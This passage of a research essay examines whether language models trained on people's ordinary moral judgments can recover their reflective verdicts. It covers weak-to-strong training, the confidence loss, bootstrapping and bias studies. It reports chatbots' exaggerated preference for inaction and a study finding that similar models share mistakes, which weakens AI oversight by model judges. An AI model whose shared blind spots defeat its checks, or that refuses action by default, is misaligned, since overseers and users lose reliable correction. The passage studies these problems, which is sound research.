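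When asked what was right, every model favoured reporting in most conditions, with a median rate above 90 per cent. The rate was much lower when the models predicted what people do, and it depended heavily on the relationship. One model, o3-mini, answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary because friendship shouldn't outweigh justice, but that loyalty stops people from doing so. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions of behaviour.

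So a model can represent what people usually do without treating it as the standard, which is part of what premise 5 needs. But the question about people concerned what they do, not what they think. Someone may see immediately that they ought to report a friend and still not do it, in which case the gap is between their judgment and their action rather than between their initial and reflective judgments.

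The models' judgments of rightness may not match what people would endorse on reflection either. The mildest assault in the study was shoving someone in a hallway during an argument. A thoughtful person might well decide not to report their brother for that, but relationships had little effect on the models' judgments of what was right. The researchers describe the models' decisions as rigid. The models may have learned an official rule, like one in an employee handbook, that differs from both what people ordinarily think and what they would think on reflection. Weak labels could then elicit the wrong concept even if they steered the model away from people's habits.

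A closer test would be to ask a model what people would say about a case immediately, and what the same people would say after spending an hour considering specified arguments. If the model gave the same answer to both questions wherever real people changed their minds, that would cast serious doubt on premise 5.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines whether 14 open models have components specific to moral judgment or use general ones for evaluating conduct. A component that responds more to moral prompts than to neutral ones might be responding to any talk of norms, or only to cue words. The study therefore also uses prompts about norms that annotators rated as hardly moral, with an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 2.8 for the moral prompts. Finding a specifically moral component would still not show whether it computes people's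 first reactions or the judgments they would endorse on reflection, since both are moral judgments.

### Biases in models' own moral answers

A model might represent the verdict people would endorse on reflection but not give it when asked. Still, if models' moral answers are more biased than ordinary people's, that counts against premise 5.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, studied *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would be no worse. According to Dolan's account of the experiments, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems to four chatbot models and 285 people from a representative US sample. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Two further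 experiments, one with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants and one with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, again found strong omission bias in the models. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Switching between "yes" and "no" versions of the Reddit questions changed people's results by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

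Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining showed neither, as did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that trying to align the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour had caused the biases.

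This result partly supports premise 5, because learning from human text did not by itself produce the bias, although a pretrained model may also avoid a consistent bias just by answering erratically. The result also counts against training on approval. The biased predictor in the hundred cases repeated people's 15 patterned mistakes, but these chatbots had a stronger bias than people, which copying alone doesn't explain. People rating a chatbot may prefer it to give cautious advice, even where they would act themselves. Their ratings would then accurately reflect what they want from a chatbot but not what they think someone should do. Centaur, which learned from people's choices in experiments rather than from which answers they liked, didn't exaggerate the bias.

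Results from a larger benchmark are more encouraging about bigger models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it to end its suffering if the driver says so. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless the driver objects. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to telling the friend to do it and "no" to objecting. Answering "no" to both means preferring inaction whatever the result.

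| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |

In all three families, the larger model was much more consistent. If omission bias simply reflected what people write, a better model of human text might show more of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias, at 6.3 per cent, but it answered "yes" to both versions 22.7 per cent of the time, so a bias towards "yes" had partly replaced the omission bias.

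The benchmark overstates how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated adherents of five ethical theories disagreed. Averaged over the eight models they tested, the rate was about 30 per cent on these dilemmas and 12 per cent on the ones they left out. Consistency also differs from reflective endorsement, since a model could choose the vivid victim under both wordings every time. And some people who answer "no" to both wordings would defend doing so, because they think causing an outcome is worse than allowing it.

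Results for other biases are mixed. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o judged people's competence from their faces, apparently with a larger bias than human participants. But *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* found most models less biased than people on one measure. On a seven-point scale of speciesism, the tendency to discount animals' interests because of their species, 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. The models may be closer to what those Americans would think on reflection, or their developers may have trained them to sound considerate. We can't tell which without the same people's judgments after reflection.

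All these comparisons assume that a model's answers reflect something stable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral answers. A model's answer to a single phrasing is therefore weak evidence for or against premise 5.

### Whether thinking changes the answer

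If a model represents the reflected verdict but tends to give the ordinary one, its answers should change when it reasons first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested this by running five models with reasoning off and on, though Gemini's lowest setting still allowed a little reasoning. Each model judged 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current policy dilemmas, three times in each mode. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict.

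| Model | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and it changed the stated justification more often than the verdict. The models' immediate answers may already express whatever they know about reflected judgments. Or the models may not have reflected much, since Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a sentence or two.

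With reasoning, overall agreement among the models rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the uncertainty range for this increase includes zero. Madur also selected those scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so agreement would probably rise somewhat on any second attempt. Even if reasoning did lead different models towards the same conclusions, that would be only a hint that they share a concept of the reflected verdict, since they could also converge on a shared mistake.

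*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found a much larger difference. It asked two OpenAI models for advice 1,000 times on each of two trolley cases. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever to divert the trolley 41.5 per cent of the time, and the reasoning model o1-mini 99.2 per cent. GPT-4o recommended pushing a man off a footbridge 0 per cent of the time, and o1-mini 40.1 per cent. These are different models with different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. It also isn't obvious that people would come to favour pushing the man if they thought for longer.

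The way a model is asked to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons at all. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on their dilemmas. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a general moral principle before the verdict, reduced the average rate of answering "no" to both versions. Asking the model to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again increased that rate, as did asking it to imagine the reversed version first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction may use further reasoning to rationalise it. The two prompts that reduced the rate also moved some answers to "yes" on both versions.

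*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that sometimes act against their own stated moral judgment. Before choosing, a model either reasoned about what was at stake or did an unrelated task of the same length. Llama 3.1 made norm-breaking choices about 30 per cent as often after moral reasoning as after the unrelated task. For OLMo 3, which seldom finished its reasoning within the space allowed, the figure was about 73 per cent. Reasoning brought more of the models' choices into line with a judgment they already had. This is the kind of elicitation premise 5 describes, but it brings out the model's own judgment, and would presumably bring out a biased judgment just as readily.

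### When student and supervisor share mistakes

A strong student can correct its supervisor only where it knows better. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this depends on the two making different mistakes. For yes-or-no answers, their measure of similarity reduces to

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

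The observed overlap is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent. Without correcting for expected overlap, two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence.

Suppose two untrained students each give the reflected verdict in 88 of the hundred cases. The first makes 12 of the 15 patterned mistakes that people make. The second makes its 12 mistakes in cases that people get right. For both students, the expected overlap with people is 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20, or about 0.73. The observed overlap is 0.92 for the first student and 0.68 for the second, so their similarities to people are about 0.71 and −0.18.

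In each of the 100 cases, people, the second student, or both know the right answer. But people and the first student both get the same 12 cases wrong. The two students are equally accurate, but premise 5 fails for the first student in exactly the cases where people need correcting.

Goel and colleagues trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on each of 15 datasets, for 180 training runs. Students gained more from their supervisors' labels on tasks where the two models were less alike. This correlation was statistically significant, but other differences between tasks might explain part of it. They also estimate that weak-to-strong training could achieve more than earlier work suggested if a method made full use of what each model has learned that the other hasn't.

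A value predictor probably resembles the first student, because it learns about morality from the people whose judgments later become its labels. The studies of omission bias and of faces suggest that models share at least some human biases before anyone trains them as value predictors, particularly if developers start from a chatbot.

Using a second model to check the first may not help much either. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

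### Familiar questions and new ones

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because of *pretraining leakage*. Their students had probably seen many of the test tasks in some form, such as simple science questions on the internet, and knowledge that people have already written down may be easier to draw out than knowledge that nobody has written down. Their test with AlexNet, in which the student had never seen a label for any picture, suggests that drawing out knowledge doesn't depend entirely on such leakage. But pictures of cats resemble one another, so a model can learn the category from the pictures alone. Descriptions of dilemmas don't reveal what people would conclude about them, unless the text also contains the conclusions.

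Leakage is partly an advantage for a value predictor. If the goal is to predict what careful people think about vivid victims, it helps that the model was trained on what careful people wrote about them. It doesn't matter that the model reproduces their conclusion instead of deriving it.

The written record is a biased sample of people's reflection, though. A person who thinks hard about a gut reaction and decides it was right has less reason to write about it than someone who changes their mind. Philosophers also publish far more moral argument than nurses do. A model may therefore overestimate how often reflection overturns a first reaction, and may predict the second thoughts of people who enjoy moral argument instead of the donor's.

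The objection is stronger for questions that people haven't yet discussed. Christiano and colleagues mention judging whether an alien form of life matters morally, which might require concepts that humans don't have. A person facing such a question can consult their own reactions, argue with friends and come up with a new idea. A model has to extend a pattern from older questions, and several extensions may fit all of the text equally well. Models often give sensible answers about situations that nobody has described before, but most such situations combine familiar considerations in a new way.

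Existing tests can't easily distinguish recalling an answer from working it out. Madur drew many scenarios from well-known philosophical and psychological writing. When answering without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, and most of the other 21 were cases that moral philosophers also dispute. We would expect this pattern equally from models that had learned where published opinion has settled and from models that reason well about ethics.

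An experimenter could separate these explanations by training a model only on text from before a moral debate, giving it the arguments people later made, and checking whether it predicts which arguments changed minds. Success would be much better evidence for premise 5 than any verdict on the trolley problem. The experimenter would still have to decide which changes in opinion came from reflection and which from fashion or pressure.

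## The confidence loss applied to value judgments

A model that represents what the donor would conclude on reflection may stop giving that verdict once developers train it on her ordinary choices. Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss to limit this kind of damage. The loss trains the student partly on the supervisor's label and partly on the student's own current answer, so the student can keep a confident prediction that conflicts with the label.

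### The training target

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability *f* on some question, and the supervisor's label gives it a probability *w*. A weak model's label is a probability because the model can be unsure. With human labellers, *w* could be the share of people who answered "yes". The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is lowest when the student's probability equals a target. In plain training the target is simply *w*. With the confidence loss it is

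target = (1 − α) × *w* + α × *r*

Here *r* is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight on it.

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch of training examples, instead of fixing it at 0.5. They chose it so that exactly half of the student's predictions rounded to 1, because their datasets had about equal numbers of each answer. They also raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the student learns almost entirely from the labels at first. The final value of α was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

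### Results so far

On the language tasks, the confidence loss helped most when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. Median PGR rose from about 0.25 with plain training to nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets, so tuning doesn't explain the result for the largest student.

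The confidence loss seems to have worked as intended. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes, and in a few settings they matched the correct answers more often than they matched the weak labels. Overfitting also shrank. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing the stopping point by the correct answers instead of the weak labels added about 5 points to PGR, compared with about 15 under plain training.

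But the method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also helped little, or did harm, when the supervisor was nearly as capable as the student, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. When every question included the supervisor's verdict, the method's PGR averaged only 0.046, compared with 0.002 for plain training. A different method did best on ChatGPT reward modelling. The experimenters first trained the student on the text of the chatbot answers, ignoring which ones people preferred.

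Later experiments with open models have had mixed results. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared several versions of the loss on three sets of questions, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. An adaptive version changes the balance between the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction as training proceeds (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2025). The table gives the PGR for each method, first with GPT-2 as the supervisor and then with the more capable Qwen-1.8B.

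| Method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.46, 0.45 | 0.04, 0.18 | 0.21, 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61, 0.59 | −0.11, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.21 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 0.32, 0.60 | −0.08, 0.26 | 0.03, 0.09 |
| Lang and colleagues' selective method | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.45 |

GPT-2 was about 65 per cent accurate on both SciQ and BoolQ. Yet the confidence loss raised PGR by 0.15 on SciQ and lowered it by the same amount on BoolQ, where the student ended up less accurate than GPT-2. A developer who knew how accurate people's ordinary judgments are would therefore still not know whether to use the loss.

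The evidence on preferences is weaker still. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six datasets about which chatbot answers are more helpful or less harmful, using a Llama and a Qwen student for each. The confidence loss beat plain training in six of the twelve combinations. On average, it left students 1.56 percentage points less accurate than a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with 1.01 points for plain training. On other datasets that tested the same quality, helpfulness or harmlessness, the shortfalls were nearly the same, at 6.27 points with the confidence loss and 6.37 with plain training. As in the ChatGPT experiment, the "correct" labels were ordinary preferences or, in one dataset, scores from GPT-4.

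### Two students, one label

Suppose 80 per cent of people would ordinarily help the child in the photograph but would choose the larger group on reflection. The label for "help the child" is 0.8. Suppose also that α is 0.75, the threshold is 0.5, and two students differ only in their own predictions.

| Student's prediction for the child | Rounded | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2 |
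| 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.95 |

Plain training would move both students towards 0.8. The confidence loss instead moves the student at 0.3 down to 0.2, so it keeps the reflected verdict and becomes more confident in it. It moves the student at 0.6 up to 0.95, making that student more biased than the people who supplied the label.

How far the student can resist a label depends on α. When its prediction rounds to 0, the target is (1 − α) × *w*, and this is below 0.5 only if

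α > 1 − 1/(2*w*)

If the label is 0.8 and the student disagrees, the target falls on the student's side only when α exceeds 0.375. When α exceeds 0.5, the target falls on the student's side whatever the label. At 0.75, then, the label for a case can no longer directly reverse the student's answer to that case, but the labels can still change the answer through what the student learns from other cases and what it learns before α has risen.

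The outcome could depend on that early period. α passes 0.375 halfway through its rise to 0.75, a tenth of the way through training. Until then, the target in this case favours the child whatever the student predicts. If the student's prediction rises from 0.3 to above 0.5 in that time, the loss will afterwards reinforce the bias it was supposed to prevent. Students quickly copied errors on long questions, and a photograph is about as easy to detect as length. Developers could start with a higher α, but the student would then have less time to learn the task from the labels.

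Some experimenters have used much lower weights. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) set α to 0.2 on a task about harmless answers and found a slight improvement. It used the low weight because the confidence term was unstable in small batches. With that weight, the student at 0.3 would have a target of 0.64, so training would still push it towards the child.

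The same paper reports better results from combining the confidence term with *reverse* cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of prediction and label in the formula. This is unlikely to help with a bias that most people share, because reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student is certain of the answer with the higher probability in the label. A label of 0.8 for the child therefore pushes the student's prediction for the child towards 1.

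### What the student has to know already

The two-student calculation shows that the main condition for success is that the student's own prediction already favours the reflected verdict in cases where ordinary and reflected judgments differ. Its predictions must also be reliable in the other cases, because the loss preserves wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

In the hundred cases of vivid victims and larger groups, plain training produced a predictor that was right in 85. Suppose the confidence loss lets the student keep its own verdict wherever that departs from the pattern in the labels. Let *p* be the share of the 15 patterned mistakes on which the student favours the reflected verdict, and *q* the share of the 80 correctly judged cases on which it favours the wrong one. If it still gets the 5 random slips right, then

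cases right = 85 + 15*p* − 80*q*

The loss is an improvement only if *p* is more than about 5.3 times *q*, because people are right much more often than they are wrong. A student with *p* = 0.6 corrects 9 mistakes. If it also spoils 5 per cent of the good judgments, it ends with 90 cases right and a PGR of 0.5. If it spoils 15 per cent, it ends with 82 right and a PGR of 0.1, below the 0.25 from plain training.

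Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss in all 180 of their training runs. They sorted test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a strong model trained on correct answers was right. Students gave the correct answer 71.9 per cent of the time when only the strong model was right, and 42.2 per cent of the time when only the supervisor was right. So students usually followed what a strong model would have answered, even when it was wrong. The study didn't include training without the confidence loss for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the loss.

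Their finding that students gain less from supervisors that resemble them also comes from these runs. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a loss that mixes standard and reverse cross-entropy according to the supervisor's confidence, measured for yes-or-no questions by the label's distance from 0.5. Letting the student overrule only uncertain labels might reduce *q* if supervisors err mostly when they are unsure. But when a vivid photograph sways nearly everyone, the label will be confident and wrong.

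A supervisor's confidence can also mean different things on different datasets. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained five small models on different preference datasets. Four had broadly similar confidence distributions, but the fifth's was noticeably different. A rule for overruling uncertain labels would need adjusting for each new set of human judgments.

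Developers can't find *p* and *q* by checking the student against additional ordinary judgments. The student that corrects 9 mistakes and spoils 4 good judgments agrees with ordinary judgments in 95 − 9 − 4 = 82 cases. A student that corrects nothing and spoils 13 good judgments also agrees in 82, but it is right in only 72, for a PGR of −0.4. Developers need some correct labels to tell the two students apart, though Li and Cai prove for linear models that one limited set of facts about the truth determines whether training on the weak labels helps.

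### How many answers should be "yes"

In the language experiments, Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets so that about half of the correct answers were "yes". Where one answer made up more than 55 per cent of a dataset, they dropped examples of it at random until the two were equal. They could do this because they knew the correct answers. A developer who has only people's ordinary judgments doesn't know how often people would choose the child on reflection, so doesn't know where to put the threshold.

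When the answers aren't balanced, Burns and colleagues recommend using the weak supervisor's predictions to estimate the share of the student's predictions that should round to 1. For values, this can bring the bias back even when the student has none. Suppose that people would choose the child in 40 cases out of 100 on reflection, but ordinarily choose the child in 55. The extra 15 are the patterned mistakes. Suppose also that a student predicts more than 0.5 in the right 40 cases and 0.3 in the 15 that people get wrong. If the developer requires 55 predictions to round to 1, the threshold has to drop below 0.3, and those 15 cases round to "help the child". Their target is then 0.95, instead of the 0.2 it would have been with a threshold of 0.5.

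Fixing the threshold at 0.5 avoids this problem but may cause others. Balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, but it improved results considerably in a few settings. Burns and colleagues also tried simpler losses that push predictions away from 0.5, which did badly without balancing or when one answer was much more common. Without some constraint, a student that slightly favours "yes" could reinforce that tendency until it answers "yes" to nearly everything.

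Even if the share of "yes" answers is correct overall, it will vary between batches. In a random batch of 32 questions, the number of correct "yes" answers will typically differ from 16 by about two. A rule that requires exactly 16 will then round about two cases the wrong way, even if the student can answer every question correctly. This error is proportionally smaller in larger batches.

When a question compares two options, developers can solve this problem simply by putting the options in random order and asking whether the first is better. The correct answer is then "yes" about half the time under both ordinary and reflected judgments. Reward models already compare pairs, so the threshold is less of a problem for them. It remains a problem for questions about a single act, such as whether an excuse is valid.

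For those questions, developers could ask a random sample of people to reflect and use the share who then answer "yes". With one case per person, about 100 answers would give the share to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to within 5, with 95 per cent confidence. A full training set would be far larger. But developers couldn't tell from the overall share which cases people would change their minds about. The share could be correct for all dilemmas together but wrong for those with photographs, if people make the opposite mistake in other dilemmas.

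### Where people reasonably disagree

On a factual question, rounding is harmless if it gives the right answer, because the answer is 0 or 1. But a value predictor often has to represent a division of opinion. Suppose that after reflection 40 per cent of people would choose the child and 60 per cent the group, and that the ordinary label is also 0.4. A student that predicts 0.4 is right, but with α = 0.75 the confidence loss gives it a target of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, as if only 10 per cent of people would choose the child.

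The loss also exaggerates small differences. If the label and the student's prediction are both 0.49 in one case and both 0.51 in another, the targets are about 0.12 and 0.88. An AI system that optimises against the predictor would treat two nearly identical divisions of opinion as clear and opposite verdicts. PGR depends only on which side of the question each prediction falls on, so it can't measure this damage.

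Removing the rounding doesn't work, however. If the target is a mixture of the label and the student's current prediction, training moves the prediction in the same direction as plain training, but more slowly:

*f* − [(1 − α) × *w* + α × *f*] = (1 − α) × (*f* − *w*)

Rounding allows the student to keep disagreeing with the label. Without it, a student trained with α = 0.75 approaches the label at a quarter of the usual speed and eventually copies it.

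Burns and colleagues also tried a *product* loss, which has no threshold. It multiplies the label's probability for each answer by the student's and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a label of 0.8 and a student at 0.3, the target is

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

This target still favours the child. The student's prediction can override the label only if it is further from 0.5 than the label, which here means below 0.2. That would stop a student that leans slightly the other way from overturning good judgments, but it would also leave more biases in place. The product loss still pushes divided opinions further from 0.5. When student and label are both at 0.4, the target is about 0.31.

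It improved on plain training in two of Burns and colleagues' language tasks but did worse than the main version. In Lang and colleagues' comparison, the two versions had similar PGRs in five of the six pairings, including BoolQ with GPT-2, where both failed.

Another solution is to keep a frozen copy of the student from before training. If the label was 0.8 and the frozen copy predicted 0.3, a target made of one quarter label and three quarters frozen prediction would stay at 0.425. This favours the group without rounding anything. If the label and frozen prediction were both 0.4, the target would stay at 0.4. However, the frozen copy must already be able to answer the question, and it can't learn anything useful from the labels.

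Le and colleagues use a frozen copy differently. Their method, Anchor, trains the student on the weak labels and penalises it when its internal representation of an answer moves far from the frozen model's. On average, anchored reward models were 0.11 points more accurate on their own datasets than strong models trained on correct labels. Their average shortfall on other datasets was 5.45 points, compared with 6.27 for the confidence loss. Heavier penalties made the results worse because the students then learned too little from the labels.

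Anchor doesn't force divided opinions towards 0 or 1, which makes it better suited to values. But the training labels still reward the student for reporting people's ordinary judgments.

### Whose judgment the student keeps

Suppose someone asks whether a father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons when the money could treat several strangers' children. Eighty per cent of the labellers think he may, and they would still think so after reflection. The student leans towards impartiality and assigns "yes" a probability of only 0.3. With α = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the training target for "yes" is 0.2.

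These are the same numbers as in the successful correction of the vivid-victim bias, where the loss preserved the verdict the labellers would reach on reflection, but here it replaces that verdict with someone else's. The calculation uses only the label and the student's prediction, and neither indicates whether the labellers would change their minds.

This difficulty hardly arises for science questions. If a capable model confidently disagrees with a weak one about digestion, the disagreement is evidence about digestion. On a question of value, the student's leaning may come from a good understanding of what these labellers would conclude on reflection, but it may also come from philosophers' writing about impartiality, or from an earlier round of chatbot training, which can create biases that people don't have. The loss makes the student more confident in its leaning whatever its source.

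One of Le and colleagues' reward models may illustrate the problem. A Llama student learned from a smaller model's labels on HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences from human annotators. With the confidence loss, the student reached 71.9 per cent accuracy on that dataset, below both the 75.7 per cent it reached without it and its supervisor's 74.0 per cent. On Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 54.4 to 61.0 per cent. The student may have kept a more general idea of a helpful answer at the expense of what the HelpSteer3 annotators wanted. That would be good for a general-purpose chatbot but bad for a model meant to represent those annotators. This is only one case, and the Qwen student trained on the same dataset showed a different pattern.

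Developers could respond by asking the student what these particular labellers would conclude after an hour with the best arguments on each side, instead of asking whether the father may pay for the lessons. The student's own prediction would then be about the labellers, so its disagreement with a label would at least be relevant evidence, though the prediction could still be wrong. Training on ordinary labels could also teach the student to ignore the part of the question about reflection, since the labellers gave those labels without reflecting.

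Another reply is Lang and colleagues' selective method, which uses the student's answer only where there is reason to think it is more likely to be right than the weak label. They trained a classifier on science questions with known answers to predict whether the student would answer a question correctly. On a new task, the student trained on its own answer when the classifier's score was above 0.8. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The method had the highest PGR in all six pairings and avoided the failure on BoolQ.

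The same idea could work for values if developers had the labellers' reflected judgments on some questions. They could train a classifier to recognise when the student's verdict matches what the labellers conclude on reflection, then apply it to questions where the labellers have given only ordinary judgments. In the piano case, a good classifier would give the student a low score, and the labellers' verdict would stand.

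It is uncertain whether such a classifier would work on new moral questions. Lang and colleagues' classifier scored 0.89 on other science questions, about 0.8 on reading and common sense, and 0.48 on mathematical word problems, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Similarly, a classifier trained on dilemmas about charity might not be able to judge when the student is right about family.

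*Trust Functions* applies a similar test to the labels instead of the student. A small network is trained on correctly labelled examples to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, which of its labels are right. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest scores. On general-knowledge questions, students trained this way were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct answers in five of eight pairings, and better in one. The method worked on new datasets in the same format, but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers can't record human labellers' internal activity like this, so a version for values would have to rely on features of the case and of how people answered.

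## Other methods that use only ordinary judgments

The confidence loss lets a student keep its own answer but doesn't help it reach a better one. To get more out of weak supervision, researchers have also tried putting intermediate models between supervisor and student, first training the student on unlabelled text, discarding doubtful labels, and using no labels at all. Some economists and computer scientists prefer to model people's mistakes explicitly and correct for them. A developer who has only ordinary judgments could adapt any of these methods to values, but would need something other than the labels to separate bias from value.

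### Bootstrapping in small steps

Bootstrapping replaces one large step from weak supervisor to strong student with several small ones. The smallest model labels examples for a slightly larger model, which then labels examples for an even larger one. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the larger students, because plain training there works well across small gaps in size but badly across large ones. The gain was small on the language tasks and absent on reward modelling, which makes sense because plain training on those tasks did no worse across large gaps than across small ones.

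*Trust Functions* reports a larger gain in chess. Its chain ran from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, and each student trained only on labels that a separate network had scored as reliable. The final model solved 48.2 per cent of test puzzles, compared with 44.1 per cent when it trained directly on the smallest model's filtered labels and 40.0 per cent when it trained on an equal number of correct answers. Without the filter, chaining added only one point to direct training (39.1 per cent against 38.1), so most of the improvement depended on the filter, which had learned from puzzles with known solutions. The filter's choice of puzzles mattered more than its removal of wrong labels, which explains only a small part of its benefit. A directly trained student solved 43.6 per cent when given correct answers to the puzzles the filter selected, compared with 40.0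 per cent when given correct answers to an unfiltered set.

For values, the counterpart is a series of small steps of reflection. One model might predict what people would say after five more minutes of thought, and the next might start from those predictions and add another five minutes. If developers have only ordinary judgments, models have to predict the result of every step, because nobody has done the reflecting.

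Plain bootstrapping, with no reflection added between steps, would give the second student a clearer example of the bias to learn from than the first student had. In the hundred cases of vivid victims and larger groups, the first student averages out people's 5 random errors but keeps their 15 patterned ones. Its labels are more accurate than people's, at 85 per cent instead of 80, but all the remaining errors follow the pattern.

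So each step has to correct something. Suppose it corrects a share *c* of the remaining mistakes and spoils a share *s* of the good verdicts. The number of mistakes *m* then changes to

new *m* = (1 − *c*) × *m* + *s* × (100 − *m*)

After many steps, *m* approaches 100*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*). If each step corrects 30 per cent of the mistakes and spoils 2 per cent of the good verdicts, the 15 mistakes fall to about 12, then 10, and eventually about 6. If each step spoils 6 per cent instead, the mistakes eventually rise to nearly 17. The chain reduces the mistakes below 15 only if *c* is more than about 5.7 times *s*.

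Even this is optimistic, because the formula gives every mistake the same chance of correction at every step. If the model's simulated donor never notices that a photograph is no evidence of need, further steps won't correct that mistake. Small steps can also hide a change of values. A donor might approve each five-minute revision yet end up with a view she would have rejected at the start. In the chain of delegates that Christiano and colleagues describe, a real person at least chooses each successor.

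### Training on records of deliberation

Burns and colleagues' best method for reward modelling was to train the student on the text of the answers before showing it any preferences. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. The method was meant to make the relevant concept more *salient*, meaning more prominent in the model's internal representations and so easier to learn from a few labels. Earlier research had found that a model trained on online reviews learns to represent whether a review is favourable without being explicitly trained to.

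The counterpart would be to train a value predictor on records of people deliberating, such as transcripts of hospital ethics committees and citizens' assemblies, before training it on ordinary judgments. This assumes that the records make considered reasons more salient to the predictor than first reactions. But an ethics committee may begin with a patient's moving story, and a transcript full of such stories could make vividness more salient too. The method also assumes that the labellers would reason roughly as the committee does.

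Another difficulty is that the model is then trained on the ordinary judgments, which still reward the bias. In the rough calculation for the hundred cases, each label favoured the ordinary reading over the reflected one by a factor of about 1.35. Suppose reading transcripts makes the model a hundred times more inclined towards the reflected reading. About 15 labels would cancel that advantage. Real fine-tuning isn't ideal reasoning, but the calculation suggests that reading transcripts first would work best with very little training on labels. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues reached a PGR of 30 to 40 per cent on reward modelling when they combined the extra text with stopping at the student's true peak, which they needed correct labels to find.

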